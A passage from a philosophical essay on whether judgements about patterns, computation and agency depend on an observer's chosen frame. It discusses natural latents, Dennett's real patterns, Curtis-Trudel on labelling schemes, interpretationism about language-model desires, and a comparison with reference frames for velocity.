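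Another approach is to limit the number of hypotheses without measuring their length. Aaronson describes a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in which the observer chooses a list of *N* hypotheses that includes the right one. To be confident that any hypothesis that fits all the data will also be right in most new cases, the observer needs

*m* = (1/ε) × ln(*N*/δ)

random examples, where ε is the acceptable share of errors and δ is the acceptable risk of being misled. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, about 7,600 examples are enough for 99.9% confidence of being right at least 99% of the time. The hypotheses can use "green" or "grue", because only their number matters. However, the new cases must come from the same distribution as the examples. No emerald from 2030 is available today, so the theorem can't tell us which colour to expect then.

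### Variables that different observers must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to identify variables that don't depend on the observer's language. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable they infer rather than observe. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

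Her latent has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same temperature in either part, and once we know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one part give us almost no information about those in the other.

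Suppose Alice uses temperature and Bob uses something else. His latent must also meet the mediation condition, so it contains all the information that either part of the gas gives about the other. Since we can work out the temperature from either part alone, his latent must determine it too. If Bob's latent is also natural, each of the two latents determines the other, so they contain the same information.

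Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂. He can also use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem's conclusion. In one example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. All biases are equally likely at the start. Someone who sees only the second batch can almost always tell which side won the first. Their average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side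 won the first batch.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact natural latent must be a quantity that we can work out with certainty from either part alone, and the parts must be independent once we know it. The heights of two brothers are related, but we can't work out the genes and upbringing that explain the connection from either height alone. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions. It therefore can't settle the dispute about emeralds, because people who expect green and people who expect grue make different predictions for 2030.

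There is some evidence that trained networks share variables with each other and with people. Wentworth and Lorell mention that researchers can merge some networks successfully and find concepts in them that people recognise. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have a good idea of what words might refer to. But their paper doesn't test whether any network's variables meet its two conditions. It suggests that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since a natural latent is the least information that explains the connection between the parts. This is plausible but isn't part of the theorem. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) presents a different theory, in which networks trained to classify recover hidden features of their data. That would also explain why networks resemble each other, but it doesn't show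 that the features are natural latents.

The conditions exclude the serial numbers in Sutter's proof, because neither the left pair nor the right pair alone determines an input's number. But they also exclude the result of the left comparison, which the right pair doesn't determine. Natural latents capture what different parts of the world have in common, so they are a poor guide to the steps of an algorithm.

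Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob represents it in a usable form. He might record the position and speed of every molecule in one part of the gas and never calculate the temperature. His record determines the temperature, but a translator would have to calculate it, much as the waterfall's translator has to find the chess moves.

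## Whether a verdict that depends on a chosen frame is arbitrary

Finding the simplest description of a system still requires choosing a language to state it in, and tests for agency require similar choices of boundary, variables or candidate goals. Searle infers that nothing in the physics of an object makes it a computer, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Other philosophers agree that the answer depends on a choice but deny that this makes it arbitrary.

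### Bars in the noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is really in the data and not just in the observer's mind. He had a computer program print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, then added varying amounts of random noise to the frames. The bars are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

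Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars" and then listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. If the noise has flipped one dot in a hundred, an efficient list takes about 73 bits on average. At one in ten it takes about 420 bits, and at one in four about 730. At one in two it takes 900, so mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. By this test the bars are real in five of the frames but not in the sixth, although the same program printed all six.

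If we converted a noisy frame into a string of letters and digits, most people would no longer notice the bars, but the short description would still exist. An observer also can't create a pattern by naming it. Someone could call the frames A to F and send a single letter instead of 900 bits, but Dennett replies that a system of names has to cover every frame that might turn up. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so in the worst case a name is as long as the list of dots.

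Dennett moves from dots to goals using the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. This rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid. But people who watch the grid soon start talking about larger objects, such as gliders, which are groups of five cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four ticks. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, because cells only switch on and off, but "the glider will reach the corner" is still a good prediction if nothing gets in the way.

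People can even build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and other shapes. One design, which can also copy itself, needs about 10¹³ cells and would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Suppose such a computer plays chess. We could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or we could ask what a good player would do. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less computation.

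Dennett's test is too lenient to identify agents because it compares a description only with the complete list, whereas Orseau and colleagues' method compares it with a rival explanation. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's assumption that a high-level model is a compressed record of low-level details.

### When two observers both win their bets

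Two observers may find different patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones sees bars and treats the many exceptions as noise. Brown finds some order in the exceptions, which makes his description more complicated but leaves only 5% of his predictions wrong. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he also makes money betting on his predictions, and that he can place more bets because his predictions take less work. Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation an observer can do. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

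The same can happen when Brown and Jones interpret a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but their predictions sometimes differ, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes wrong, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would help him predict better. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs.

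An interpretation can still be wrong. Brown should give up his interpretation if he can defend it only by claiming that Ella mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Dennett uses astrology to argue against Richard Rorty, whom he describes as holding that such patterns exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Observers can therefore choose among the patterns that help them predict, but whether a pattern helps doesn't depend on their choice.

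### One pack or fifty-two cards

Brown and Jones start with the same recorded dots, whereas someone who labels the states of Putnam's rock also decides what to record, and so can always produce a perfectly regular sequence of As and Bs. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel accepts that every sufficiently complex object runs every computation under some labelling, but denies that this makes computation trivial.

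He compares computing with counting. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number of its own. We can count the same pile as one pack, 52 cards or 104 half-cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because a person who asks how many cards there are has already said what to count. The only correct answer is then 52.

Curtis-Trudel thinks a claim about computation is similarly incomplete without a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and gives each type a value. For a chip, the scheme might group voltages near 0 V as "low" and those near 3 V as "high", then assign 0 to low and 1 to high. Once we fix the scheme, the claim that the chip runs a particular program can be false.

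Suppose a laptop takes four times as long to sort 2,000 numbers as 1,000. We might explain this by saying it uses selection sort, which finds the smallest number, then searches the rest for the next smallest, and so on. Mergesort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, would take only about 2.2 times as long. If the laptop runs both algorithms, we can't explain its slowness by saying it runs selection sort. But under a fixed scheme for reading its memory, it may run selection sort and not mergesort.

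Fixing a scheme is not enough. Curtis-Trudel says that, given Putnam's labels, we can predict that the rock will be in state A after state B, but this prediction can't fail because Putnam fitted the labels to the record. Similarly, if we defined a "portion" of the card pile as one seventeenth of whatever is there, the pile would contain 17 portions, but we would have learned nothing about it.

Curtis-Trudel therefore also needs good reasons to choose one scheme over another. Engineers design chips to have two stable voltages, so they have a reason to group states by voltage. A scheme for the brain should fit what neuroscientists know about its structure and help explain behaviour such as grasping. Schemes that predict accurately in new situations are better than schemes that fit only the past. Some choices remain conventional, such as whether a high voltage means 1 or 0, which differed between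 early computers.

He doubts there is an informative general rule for choosing schemes. He also accepts an odd consequence. Suppose the best scheme for chips groups states by voltage, the best scheme for brains groups them partly by chemistry, and neither applies to the other kind of system. Then neither kind of system computes relative to the other's scheme. Scientists who use different schemes may misunderstand each other until they say which ones they are using.

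### Borrowed models

In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond thinks we can understand computational explanations without deciding what makes something a computer. Researchers have modelled the spread of disinformation with epidemic models, and traffic jams with fluid equations, without needing a definition of "fluid" that includes cars. Hospital teams have also borrowed techniques from Formula 1 pit crews for moving patients from surgery to intensive care, which doesn't imply that patients are racing cars.

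On this view, neuroscientists borrow from computer science because its tools are good at describing how a complicated system turns inputs into appropriate behaviour. Particle physics might describe a brain accurately, but its terms would make it very hard even to ask how someone memorises a list of words.

Richmond still expects explanations to do more than predict. He quotes the early AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who observed that we don't understand a magic trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat, since we want to know how it got there. A computational model of the brain should therefore describe the processes that produce behaviour.

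This requirement brings back part of the problem. To claim that a model describes the brain's processes, we have to specify which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the brain. A traffic engineer who treats the density of cars as the density of a fluid has chosen such a correspondence. If she could choose a new one after every traffic jam, her model would fit every jam. Richmond could reply that scientists have good reasons for the correspondences they use, but that reply would bring his account close to Curtis-Trudel's.

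Richmond's account is also less helpful to people who care about computation for reasons other than explaining behaviour. If having a mind consists in running the right program, then whether a machine has a mind can't depend on whether neuroscientists or engineers find it useful to describe the machine as running that program.

### Wanting a saucer of mud

Interpretationists propose rules that limit which beliefs and desires an observer can ascribe to a system. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation ascribes to it. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Lewis's version with Donald Davidson's, which it groups with behaviourist approaches.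 Lewis's version lets the observer use what happens inside Karl, so it fits well with mechanistic interpretability.

If an interpretation only had to match Karl's behaviour, countless sets of desires would fit, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player. Lewis adds that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his actions reasonable. Under the principle of charity, they should also be roughly what someone with his history ought to believe and want.

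Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. She thought we couldn't make sense of this unless he could say what was desirable about having the mud. Lewis later described two desires that may be impossible to tell apart from behaviour. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would have reason to act the same way with either desire, but a charitable interpreter would attribute the first.

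Charity also counts against the twitching robot's utility function, because twitching left, right, left isn't obviously good. Charity is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we can't get from observation alone. Interpretationists can accept this, since they think such rules are part of what it means to have a desire.

Our idea of a reasonable desire comes from human life, which is a problem when we interpret AI. A machine might pursue something that seems as pointless to us as a saucer of mud, and refusing to ascribe that goal to it could be dangerous. But evidence can override the presumption of charity. If a machine crossed a city to get some mud, and changed its route whenever we moved the mud, the goal would explain its behaviour too well to dismiss.

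### What a language model wants

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models. A language model can invent a name for something new and use it, which is hard to explain if the model only passes on what other people have written, as a library does. Interpretationists can explain it by saying that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have these attitudes, and doesn't assume that having them requires consciousness or intelligence.

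Evidence from inside a model can support or undermine such interpretations. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment on the network that plays Othello. Because a probe might compute the board state itself, researchers changed the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that when writing poetry, the model activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line that ends in one. This makes it more reasonable to say that the model is aiming for a rhyme.

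*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that choices between pairs of options, like those in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, can't show that a model has desires that motivate it. People show they value one thing more than another by working harder for it. A model that only has to name its preferred option can't do this, so a better test would let it put more effort into some outcomes than others.

*Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams 2023) adds pleasant and unpleasant feelings to the facts that determine the correct interpretation. This addition is meant to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. On this account, what a language model wants could depend partly on whether it feels anything.

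Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He argues that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the underlying model or hardware. Which of these we choose can affect the goals we ascribe. If one user asks a model to argue for a tax and another asks it to argue against the tax, the model seems to have conflicting goals, but the entity in each conversation has only one.

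### The comparison with velocity

Physicists are used to quantities that depend on a frame. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train passes a platform at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither is her "real" velocity, but it doesn't follow that her velocity is a matter of opinion. If an object has velocity *v* in one frame, and a second frame moves at velocity *u* in the same direction relative to the first, the object's velocity in the second frame is

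*v*′ = *v* − *u*.

Near the speed of light, *c*, we need Einstein's version:

*v*′ = (*v* − *u*) / (1 − *uv*/*c*²).

Someone on the platform can use these rules to work out what someone on the train will measure, and which measurements will be the same in both frames. For example, at everyday speeds, the passenger approaches a man sitting further along the train at 1 metre per second in either frame, since 1 − 0 (in the train's frame) and 31 − 30 (in the platform's) are both 1.

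Abel and colleagues use the physicists' term "reference frame" for the choices behind a judgement of agency, but they don't provide rules for converting between frames. Such a rule would use a judgement in one frame, and a description of how another frame differs, to derive the judgement in the other. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they suggest that researchers could investigate choosing frames by how well they predict or explain.

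Some results cover particular changes of frame. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't change if we double every utility, and there is a limit to how much description lengths can differ between two programming languages. But neither result covers changes to a system's boundary. On Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If we add the process that designed it, the larger system is an agent, but if we add only the wall it hangs on, the larger system is not. So we can't work out the new verdict just from the old one and the fact that the boundary has grown. A complete causal model might let us calculate the verdict for every boundary, but we would have to apply the test again each time, whereas the person on the platform only needs to know the train's speed.

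*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* avoids conversion by comparing systems only under the same choices. These include how the system is maintained, because something may remain a stable object under one maintenance policy but not under another. This is like agreeing to measure every velocity from the platform, which makes comparisons fair but doesn't help someone who has already used a different frame.

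Davidson compared different interpretations of a person to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and we can convert any reading from one scale to the other. Dennett rejected the comparison because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions about what Ella will do, and a change of units can't remove that disagreement.

Even without conversion rules, two engineers who agree on a boundary, a set of variables and a test can examine a thermostat and find that one of them was wrong about it. They can also agree on many practical questions without sharing a frame. For example, where they draw a torpedo's boundary doesn't affect whether it will turn when a ship turns.
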